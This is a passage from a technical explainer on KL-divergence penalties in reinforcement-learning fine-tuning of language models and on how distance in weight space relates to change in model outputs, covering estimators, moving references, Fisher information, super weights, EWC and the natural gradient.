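$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the current batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaces the constraint with clipping, which GRPO inherited. With $\rho$ as a token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, each token contributes

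$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

Let $\epsilon = 0.2$ and take a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10. It stops contributing once its probability passes 0.12, but the next batch starts from 0.12 and allows 0.144. After twelve batches the token could be at 0.89 without ever having exceeded the limit. Clipping therefore works like a speed limit and leaves the total distance free. (Even the speed limit is soft, since updates from other tokens can push this one past 0.12.)

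In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO runs with and without a KL penalty against the starting model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and on programming problems. Without the penalty, the reward rose and then suddenly fell as the divergence spiked, so PPO's own limit on each step evidently didn't prevent a collapse. With the penalty, training stayed stable, but both the divergence and the reward levelled off early.

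They instead had the starting model correct each response with as few edits as possible, and trained the policy towards the corrected version when it scored better. A good response needs no correction, so this constraint acts mainly on bad ones. The reward and the divergence from the starting model both kept rising, so for these tasks a large divergence was not in itself a sign of damage.

### Estimating the divergence, and its gradient

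Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. Developers estimate it from the sampled tokens. Three estimators, which Schulman described in a 2020 blog post, are standard. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

$$K_1 = -\log w, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad K_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

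$K_1$ is the log-ratio from the definition. $K_3$ has the same average, because $w - 1$ averages to zero over the policy's samples, but it can be much less noisy. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the reference gives each 0.5, the standard deviation of $K_3$ is about 150 times smaller than that of $K_1$. This advantage disappears as the policy moves away from the reference, and with the policy at 0.9 and 0.1, $K_3$ is slightly noisier than $K_1$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that the variance of $K_3$ can be infinite.

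An accurate estimate of the divergence isn't enough, however, because training uses the gradient. The weights affect the average of an estimator by changing both its value for each token and which tokens the policy samples. The true gradient includes both effects, but common implementations include only one.

If developers put the estimator in the loss, automatic differentiation computes the first effect and treats the samples as fixed. If they subtract it from the reward, the policy gradient computes the second effect and treats the estimator as a fixed number. The following table shows the gradient with respect to the first token's logit for a policy that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a reference that gives each 0.5. A positive value means that minimising the penalty lowers this logit and moves the policy back towards the reference.

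| Method | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0.368 | 0 |
| $K_2$ in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| $K_3$ in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 |

Using $K_1$ as a loss term adds noise to the gradient without restraining the policy. The reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the policy's own log-probability averages to zero over the policy's samples. The gradient of $K_2$ is correct on average, even though $K_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

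Putting $K_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of the forward KL at each token. Putting it in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign in this example. The policy gives the second token less probability than the reference does, and $K_3$ is 2.39 for that token against 0.14 for the first. Subtracting these values from the reward therefore lowers the second token's probability further and moves the policy away from the reference. Using $K_3$ in both places would give the correct gradient, 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198.

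Liu and colleagues describe how GRPO's KL penalty behaves when the policy is far from the reference. The correct gradient multiplies each sampled token's contribution by $-\log w$, while using $K_3$ in the loss multiplies it by $1 - w$. If a token has become 100 times likelier than under the reference, these factors are 4.6 and 0.99, so GRPO pulls the policy back much more weakly. If the token has become 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99, so a rare sample can cause a very large update.

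### What the choice of estimator does in training

Shah and colleagues tested these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, sampling five responses per problem from the current policy. They tried $K_1$ and $K_3$ in the reward and in the loss, each with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They then tested the models on maths and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training.

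$K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength. $K_1$ in the loss was unstable in several runs, and for Llama at every strength except 0.1. The other two combinations trained stably, and $K_1$ in the reward gave the better models. With $\beta = 0.05$, its advantage over $K_3$ in the loss, in relative terms, was as follows:

| Model | Maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
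| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The correct gradient did better on both models, but it helped one more on familiar tasks and the other more on unfamiliar tasks. Neither entropy nor forward KL, which the team also measured during training, explained the difference. For both stable combinations, a larger $\beta$ gave worse results. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, using no penalty worked best.

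The result changed when the samples were out of date. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the weights, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. This saves time but biases the gradients of all four combinations. The team trained the Qwen3 model on the Countdown puzzle, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and $\beta = 0.005$. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either $K_1$ to the reward or $K_3$ to the loss stabilised it.

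With $K_1$ in the reward, the update for each token depends on the divergence of that token and all later ones. This is correct for the divergence between whole responses, since an early token affects what follows. But Zhang and Ba (2026) argue in *EMA Policy Gradient* that including later tokens' divergence doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable, and that the penalty should be a term in the loss, so that each token's update depends only on its own divergence.

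Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method that penalises the divergence of whole responses, averaged 10.6% across seven question sets, against 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP differs from GRPO in more than one term, so other differences may account for part of the gap. Neither study establishes what would happen in the other's setting.

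Zhang and Ba also reduce the noise by using more of the probabilities that the models already compute. A modern vocabulary has roughly 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so storing every probability at every position takes too much memory. Their Top-k estimator computes the divergence exactly for a few dozen of the most likely tokens and samples one token to represent the rest. A correction term makes both the value and the gradient right on average.

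### References that move

If the reward calls for large changes to the policy, penalising divergence from a fixed reference hinders them more and more as training proceeds. Two remedies keep the penalty but let the reference move with the policy.

Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

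Their recommended setting has $\eta = 0.99$ and updates the average every ten training steps. If the policy stopped changing, the average would move halfway to it in about 690 steps. The averaging is done on the weights, but the penalty compares the averaged network's output probabilities on the sampled text with the policy's, rather than measuring the distance between their weights.

Their equations show how this differs from a fixed reference. Suppose that the reward pushes the weights steadily in one direction. With a fixed reference, the pull back grows with the distance until it balances the push, and the policy stops. With a moving average, the reference follows and the policy settles at a constant speed, which is a fraction

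$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

of the speed it would have without a penalty. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to movement in that direction. If $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.01$, the policy moves at half speed but never has to stop. This assumes that the gap is small and that the gradient changes slowly. The system becomes unstable if $\alpha\beta\lambda$ exceeds $1+\eta$ in any direction, because each correction then overshoots by more than the last.

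In the search experiment, the moving average alone raised GRPO's score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding the Top-k estimator with forward KL raised it to 42.3%, so most of the total gain came from the estimator. With reverse KL the score reached only 36.4%, but it caught up when the researchers added a term that kept the entropy higher. On six sets of maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with the moving average and 50.3% with ordinary GRPO.

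The other remedy is to reset the reference from time to time. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, did this at NVIDIA while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They kept a very small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) through eight successive runs. Late in the first run, performance on programming problems dropped sharply. They replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, restarted the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and the scores rose again. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

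By the formula for the optimum, resetting the reference once has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a run reaches $\pi^*$ and $\pi^*$ becomes the next reference, the second run multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. In the three-response example, two runs at $\beta = 1$ would end at the distribution in the $\beta = 0.5$ column. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but each reset still permits more movement away from the original model. After several resets, the penalty protects the behaviour of a recent version rather than that of the original model.

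### Whether to keep the penalty

Many teams that train reasoning models have dropped the penalty. DAPO, an influential open recipe from 2025, removed it, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows DAPO in mainly using $\beta = 0$. The main argument is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference model, and the penalty is less necessary when a program checks the answers, because such a program is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

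Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found similar results in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on maths with several values of $\beta$, and the lower values gave higher accuracy and more stable training. The reference in these runs was a sharpened version of the base model, which concentrates probability on responses that were already likely, so a strong penalty pulled the policy towards this sharpened model rather than the original. The instability at high $\beta$ may be due to that unusual reference.

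The NVIDIA team replied that the case for dropping the penalty mostly concerns base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so there was more to lose. With all else equal, entropy fell more slowly with a penalty of 0.0001 than with no penalty. They also report gains over the starting model, including 14.7% on maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these reflect the whole training recipe, not just the penalty. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format.

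Zhang and Ba also found a small penalty necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all the weights. *ARMOR*, however, continued training from the point where over-optimisation sets in and found no strength of reverse KL penalty that gave both stability and further improvement. A strong enough penalty kept the policy stable only by allowing almost no change to it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams worked under different conditions. Using the same Qwen3 model, Shah and colleagues found that training without a penalty worked best on one task with fresh samples, but a penalty prevented instability on another task with stale samples. The case for a penalty is stronger when the run is long, the samples are stale, the reward is a learned model, or the starting policy already does most of what developers want.

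In 2026, a KL penalty against the supervised model is still the textbook method for learned rewards. For verifiable rewards, and especially for agents that use tools over many turns, Lambert reports that the focus has shifted from divergence from the starting model to divergence from the policy that generated the samples. Long tasks, asynchronous training and small numerical differences between the sampling and training software can make those samples unrepresentative of the current policy. In the TMax project, instabilities grew when tasks ran past ten turns and were absent below five.

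The newer methods therefore exclude tokens on which the sampling and training policies disagree too much. The methods used for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 measure this disagreement by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the token, while DPPO estimates the divergence between their distributions directly. These methods all derive from TRPO's limit on each step, and none of them keeps the policy near its starting point. Many developers record the divergence from the starting model even when they don't penalise it. Lambert shows a healthy run with $\beta = 0$ in which this divergence rose and then fluctuated, and says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

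### Prompts and responses outside the samples

The penalty covers only the prompts developers supply, no matter how they estimate it. It may indirectly limit changes on other prompts through the shared weights, but the objective does not measure those changes.

The penalty has a similar gap on the training prompts themselves. If the policy gives some response once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 samples will include it only 1.6% of the time. The reference might have given that response, such as a careful refusal, far more often, but the KL estimate from most groups would not directly reflect the drop. If the response is new and harmful, the penalty can discourage it only when it appears in a sample.

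Mathematically, the penalty and the reward can use different prompts. Developers could sample responses to unrelated prompts and penalise the divergence there without scoring the answers. This would take extra computation, and they would have to guess in advance which behaviour was at risk. For any prompt they left out, the outcome would still depend on how changes in the network's weights affect its output probabilities.

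## Why the same distance in weights can mean very different changes in outputs

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, but how much this changes the output probabilities depends on the network. One step in weight space may leave every output unchanged, while another of the same length makes the model unusable.

### From a step in the weights to a change in the logits

Let $z(\theta)$ be the logits that a network with weights $\theta$ computes at one position in a text. The Jacobian $J(\theta)$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per weight. If an entry is 3, raising its column's weight by 0.01 raises its row's logit by about 0.03. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights changes the logits by about $J(\theta)\Delta$.

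A step of decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, so $\Delta = -\eta\lambda\theta$ and

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\lambda\, J(\theta)\,\theta$$

Developers choose $\eta$ and $\lambda$, and this fixes the step in the weights. The Jacobian comes from the network and differs from prompt to prompt. (A pull towards the starting weights works the same way, with $\theta-\theta^0$ in place of the last $\theta$.)

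In a few cases $J(\theta)\theta$ is easy to work out. If decay applied only to the matrix that produces the logits, the logits would be proportional to the decaying weights, and each step would shrink every logit by the fraction $\eta\lambda$. If a logit were the product of three weights and decay applied to all three, it would shrink about three times as fast. If a later normalisation step cancels the overall scale of a group of weights, shrinking that group has no direct effect on the logits. A transformer contains parts of each kind, so $J(\theta)\theta$ has no simple general form.

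### The same step measured as KL divergence

Now treat the KL divergence between the policies before and after a step as a function of $\Delta$. It has its minimum of zero at $\Delta = 0$, so its slope there is zero too. For small steps, that leaves the curvature:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J\right]$$

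Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and the average is over the prompts and positions of interest. The matrix in the middle describes how the probabilities $p$ change with the logits. With only two tokens and one of the logits fixed, it reduces to the number $p(1-p)$. Reverse and forward KL give the same result in this approximation.

At $\lambda = 1$, the L2-SP penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top\Delta$, which is the same expression with $F$ replaced by the identity matrix. This penalty is the same for every step of a given length, whatever its direction. With $F$, the penalty also depends on direction, and for a step along an eigenvector it is proportional to the eigenvalue. A step of length 0.1 has a penalty of $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.02$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, and zero along one with eigenvalue 0.

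$F$ also depends on the prompts it is averaged over. The same direction may have an eigenvalue of zero when the prompts are maths problems and a large one when they are history questions.

### A policy with two weights

For example, a policy with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, might choose between two tokens. The first token has the logit $z = ab$, and the second has a logit of 0. Initially, $a = 4$ and $b = 0.5$, so $z = 2$ and the first token has a probability of 0.88.

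Moving to $(2, 1)$ changes the weights by a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2} \approx 2.06$ but leaves $z$ at 2, so the KL divergence is zero. Moving from the start to $(4, 0)$ covers a distance of only 0.5 but makes the two tokens equally likely. The forward KL is then 0.33 nats and the reverse KL is 0.43 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Moving the same distance from the start to $(3.505, 0.571)$ instead leaves $z$ at 2, so the KL divergence is again zero.

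The Jacobian at the start is $(b, a) = (0.5, 4)$, and $p(1-p) \approx 0.105$, so

$$F = 0.105\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 2 \\ 2 & 16 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.026 & 0.210 \\ 0.210 & 1.680 \end{pmatrix}$$

One eigenvalue is 0, for the direction $(4, -0.5)$, in which $a$ rises and $b$ falls by the same percentage. The other is 1.71, for the direction $(0.5, 4)$, which mainly changes $b$.

Weight decay moves both weights towards zero, so its step points along $(-4, -0.5)$. About 94% of the step's squared length lies in the direction with eigenvalue zero, and the rest lowers the logit. Since $J(\theta)\theta = 0.5 \times 4 + 4 \times 0.5 = 4$, one step with the earlier values of 0.001 for $\eta$ and 0.1 for $\lambda$ lowers $z$ by 0.0004. At $(2, 1)$ the decay step is slightly more than half as long, but it lowers $z$ by the same amount.

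A single decay step produces a KL divergence of only about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, but every step moves $z$ in the same direction. If nothing counteracts the decay, $z$ falls to 1.64 after 1,000 steps, and the divergence from the starting policy reaches about 0.008, a million times larger than after one step.

The Fisher formula is reliable only for small moves. If $b$ falls by 0.05, the formula gives a divergence of 0.0021, while the exact values are 0.0022 in one direction and 0.0023 in the other. For the full move to $(4, 0)$, it gives 0.21, about half the exact reverse KL.

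### Large moves that change nothing

Weights in real transformers can offset each other in the same way as $a$ and $b$. In an attention layer, the network computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score that determines how much the current position draws on the other one. The query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every score unchanged. If the two matrices start with equal norms, this change moves the weights a distance equal to 79% of the matrices' combined norm.

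Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, identifies more such pairs. The value and output matrices of an attention layer form one, and two of the three matrices in SwiGLU, a feed-forward block common in current models, form another. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives formulas that let each attention head have its own scaling factor. The rescaling also works with rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating queries and keys. Some models normalise queries and keys before multiplying them, which cancels the scale of each matrix separately.

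Reordering is another way to move the weights without changing the function. A hidden unit is an intermediate number that a layer computes, and it has its own incoming and outgoing weights. The layer's output is a sum over its hidden units, so exchanging two units together with their weights makes no difference, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. If the units' weights are roughly uncorrelated, shuffling all of them moves the layer about 1.4 times as far as setting every weight in it to zero. (Fine-tuning is unlikely to do this, because it moves the weights in small steps and would have to pass through worse networks on the way.)

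Normalisation also allows some weights to change a lot without changing the outputs. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In most current designs, every layer normalises the stream before reading it, and so does the final step that computes the logits. Halving the input embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes into the stream therefore halves the whole stream, and normalisation cancels the difference. The outputs stay exactly the same if the embeddings are separate from the matrix that produces the logits, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Uniform decay on these weights thus has no direct effect on the outputs, although it changes how strongly later gradient steps affect the outputs.

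Plain gradient descent hardly moves the weights along directions that leave the outputs unchanged, because the loss is constant along them and its gradient is therefore at right angles to them. In the example, the gradient points along $(0.5, 4)$, whose dot product with $(4, -0.5)$ is zero. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates need not be at right angles to these directions, and weight decay also moves the weights along them. The distance the weights move under AdamW can therefore include some movement that has no effect on the model's behaviour. We can't determine how much from the algebra alone.

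We could remove some of this mismatch before measuring distance. Kim proves that each pair of matrices has exactly one rescaled version in which the two norms are equal. Rescaling $(4, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$ this way turns both into $(1.41, 1.41)$, so the distance between them becomes zero. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) more generally treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point.

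Two weight settings with a KL divergence of zero between their outputs can still respond differently to further training. A small step of plain gradient descent to increase $z$ increases it 3.25 times as much at $(4, 0.5)$ as at $(2, 1)$, because the increase is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. Kim showed the consequences in a language model with 124 million parameters. Rescaling its matrix pairs partway through training had almost no immediate effect on the validation loss, but by the end of training the model's perplexity was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered copy. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.) Periodically rebalancing the pairs brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the copy's.

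The damage came from a deliberate, severe rescaling, so ordinary fine-tuning may never produce anything like it. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) reports a milder outcome in image classifiers. Rescaling changed the flatness of the loss (how little it rises when the weights move slightly), but further training quickly restored a typical value.

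### Tiny moves that change a great deal

In some language models, a handful of weights have a very large effect on the outputs. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single one of these "super weights" to zero can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce test accuracy to the level of guessing.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions Yu's team had published. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each.

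| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B lowered the average log-probability of a token by 8.2 nats. The model's largest weights have a magnitude of about 0.83, so this moved it a Euclidean distance of at most 1.17. Changing each of its 1.28 billion weights by 0.00003 would move it about as far. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Path Not Taken* that a stored weight changes only if the update is larger than about half the gap to the next number the format can represent. For a weight of 0.02, half the gap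 is 0.00006, so rounding would erase a change of 0.00003.

A weight's size doesn't indicate its importance. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights they found in each of five other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B these had magnitudes up to 1.20, larger than any weight in OLMo-1B, yet zeroing them left the perplexity at 12.21. The original method identifies super weights by the unusual spikes they cause in the network's activations, so these five models may still have super weights among their smaller weights.

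Zeroing is a crude test because training rarely removes a weight altogether. The team also trained OLMo-1B on the science questions while changing only 4,096 weights it had selected as super weights. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, even though the training loss went down. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%. The random comparison used only one run, but the gap is very large. The team attributes the drop to large, uncoordinated changes, since more than a third of the super weights had changed by more than 10% while their neighbours stayed frozen.

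Later work found similar weak points in individual neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. As the researchers disrupted more of the critical neurons, performance broke down abruptly. The quadratic formula would miss such a breakdown because it extrapolates from the effect of very small changes.

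### What a limit on one distance guarantees about the other

It doesn't follow that distance in weight space is useless. If the weights hardly move, the outputs can't change much. Let $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $F$. Then for any step,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_{\min}\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$$

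The right-hand side supports the case for weight penalties. If $\mu_{\max}$ is bounded, limiting the distance also limits the KL divergence, at least while the step is small enough for the formula to hold. For longer moves, this requires the network's sensitivity to be limited along the whole path. In the two-weight example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.71 at the start but 4 at $(4, 0)$, so using the initial value underestimates the KL divergence between those two points.

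This guarantee is usually very loose, because $\mu_{\max}$ describes the most sensitive direction out of billions. As a made-up example, suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 and the average is 0.001. To keep the divergence below 0.01 in the worst case, we would have to limit the distance to about 0.0045. A step of that length in a random direction would typically produce a divergence of $10^{-8}$, a millionth of the limit. A distance limit strict enough to protect the most sensitive direction would therefore leave the model almost no room to learn in the others, while a looser limit would permit the kind of damage that super weights make possible.

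The left-hand side is about the opposite question, whether a KL penalty keeps the weights from moving. If the divergence is at most $K$, the distance is at most $\sqrt{2K/\mu_{\min}}$. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this bound for a single reinforcement-learning update and use it to argue that such training changes the weights only slightly. With $K = 0.01$, the distance is at most 0.14 if $\mu_{\min} = 1$ and at most 4.5 if $\mu_{\min} = 0.001$.

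If $\mu_{\min}$ is zero, a small change in outputs puts no limit on how far the weights have moved. In the two-weight policy, $(2000, 0.001)$ has the same outputs as the starting point. Symmetries guarantee zero eigenvalues in transformers too, so the theorem must assume that the update avoids all directions with an eigenvalue below some positive number. The paper does not measure that number, and says that measuring curvature directly would take too much computation in models that write long chains of reasoning.

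Some directions with a zero eigenvalue are symmetries, and moving the weights along them leaves the outputs unchanged on every prompt. Others leave the outputs unchanged on the training prompts but may change them on other prompts. A KL penalty computed on the training prompts permits movement in both kinds of direction, whereas L2-SP penalises both.

### How the two distances compared in one network

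The bounds describe extreme cases, and the typical relationship could be much closer. Benjamin and colleagues examined the typical relationship in 2018 by following a small image classifier through its training. They measured distance in function space as the root-mean-square difference between output probabilities on the same images. A few hundred images were enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent.

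Early in training, a given movement of the weights tended to change the outputs more than it did later. The ratio of output change to weight change stabilised at about the time accuracy on new images stopped improving. For most of training, the passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less.

Distance from the initial weights was a better guide. It rose with distance in function space, although the ratio between the two changed as they grew. This is mildly encouraging for L2-SP, but the network in this experiment started from random weights, and a pretrained language model might behave differently.

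Weight decay affected the relationship. It reduced the distance the weights travelled, especially late in training. The change in the function from one pass to the next grew during training without decay but shrank with it. The ratio varied in both cases, and also for a network trained on handwritten digits.

### Weighting the penalty by sensitivity

An obvious repair is to keep the weight penalty but make it stricter for the weights that affect the outputs most. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix. After a network has learned task A, it trains on task B with the loss

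$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,A})^2$$

where $\theta_{i,A}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, $F_i$ is its diagonal Fisher entry on that task, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. L2-SP is the special case in which every $F_i$ is equal.

EWC's Fisher weighting removes one arbitrary feature of L2-SP. Under L2-SP, the penalty for a 10% change in $a$ is four times as large if the model starts at $(4, 0.5)$ as if it starts at $(2, 1)$, although the effect on the output is the same. Under EWC the two penalties are equal, because the Fisher entry for $a$ is a quarter as large at $(4, 0.5)$.

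Using only the diagonal is an approximation that ignores how weights interact. The table below compares several measures for the two moves from $(4, 0.5)$, with all penalty strengths set to 1.

| Measure | Move to (2, 1) | Move to (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| EWC, diagonal Fisher | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Full Fisher matrix | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Exact reverse KL | 0 | 0.43 |

L2-SP penalises the harmless move 17 times as much as the harmful one. EWC comes much closer but still penalises the harmless move more, because it adds separate penalties for the fall in $a$ and the rise in $b$ even though the two changes cancel. The full matrix ranks the moves correctly. It still gives the harmless move a small penalty, because its formula is based on straight lines and the weights have moved too far along a curve.

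The full matrix is too large to store for a language model. With 7 billion weights it would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or 100 exabytes at two bytes each. The diagonal needs only one number per weight, which adds 14 gigabytes for this model on top of the stored starting weights. Developers also need examples of the old tasks to compute the diagonal, so EWC, like a KL penalty, protects only behaviour that the chosen examples reveal.

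Benjamin and colleagues compared EWC with a direct penalty on changes in the outputs. They trained a small network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. For the output penalty, they kept 1,024 images from earlier tasks along with the network's original outputs on them, which took less memory than the extra numbers EWC stores. The output penalty preserved accuracy on the first task better than EWC did. But they tuned the strength of the output penalty on this problem and took EWC's strength from its original publication, so the comparison may favour the output penalty.

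Another weight-based method, Synaptic Intelligence, did better than both. It penalises changes to each weight according to how much that weight contributed to reducing the loss on earlier tasks. A well-chosen weighting can therefore make a weight penalty competitive with an output penalty, at least in a small network.

### The natural gradient

The Fisher matrix can also reshape each training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and look for the step that reduces the loss most after subtracting a cost for the change in outputs. This means minimising

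$$g^\top\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta = -\frac{1}{\gamma}F^{-1}g$. This is the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s. It takes longer steps in directions that hardly affect the outputs and shorter steps in directions that affect them strongly. For small steps, TRPO's limit on the KL divergence gives the same direction.

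In the two-weight example, $F$ has no inverse because one of its eigenvalues is zero. The pseudo-inverse is usually used instead, and a step computed with it does not move the weights along the corresponding eigenvector. To first order, a natural-gradient step that raises $z$ then has the same effect at every setting with $ab = 2$, including $(4, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$, unlike a plain gradient-descent step.

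Adam also adjusts the step for each weight, but it doesn't achieve this. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ halves the gradient of $a$, and Adam cancels the change by dividing by the typical gradient size. The step for $a$ therefore stays the same length, but it would have to double to keep the two models equivalent. Kim proves that no standard optimiser keeps such models equivalent at a shared learning rate. For AdamW to do so, the learning rate for $a$ would have to double and its weight decay would have to halve.

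Computing the exact natural gradient is as impractical as storing the full Fisher matrix, so implementations approximate it. They often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $F$ before inverting it, which amounts to an L2 penalty on the step. Benjamin and colleagues tried a related method that needs less computation. Their algorithm calculates an ordinary step, measures how much it would change the outputs on a batch of examples, and corrects the step to reduce that change.

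The correction did better than plain gradient descent but worse than Adam in a recurrent network that read digits one pixel at a time. On an image classifier, it helped early in training but not at the end, when both methods used the same learning rate.

Like TRPO and clipping, the natural gradient limits the change in outputs at each step but not the total distance from the starting policy.

### Priors over weights and priors over functions

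The mismatch between the two distances also appears in the Bayesian interpretation of regularisation. A KL penalty acts as a prior over responses. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that an L2 penalty corresponds to a zero-centred Gaussian prior over weights. Minimising a suitable loss plus the L2 penalty finds the most probable weights under that prior.

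A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, but which one depends on the network. If a logit is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. An L2 penalty on $a$ and $b$ therefore doesn't express a belief that logits are normally distributed.

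The most probable weights needn't give the most probable function either. Rudner and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Wolpert that relates the two densities:

$$\log p(f) = \log p(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\big(J^\top J\big)$$

where $J$ now collects the derivatives of the outputs on a chosen set of inputs. The last term corrects for how the network stretches or compresses weight space. It has the same problem of size as the Fisher matrix, since $J^\top J$ has a row and a column for every weight. In the two-weight example, its determinant is zero and the correction is undefined. The same happens wherever a continuous symmetry lets the weights move without changing the outputs.

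Rudner's team avoided this term by penalising both the size of the weights and the outputs on a set of extra inputs. In tests on classifiers, this method gave better estimates of uncertainty and near-perfect detection of inputs from unfamiliar categories. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective on Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* proposes another substitute, which uses the Jacobian to approximate a measure of the function's size.

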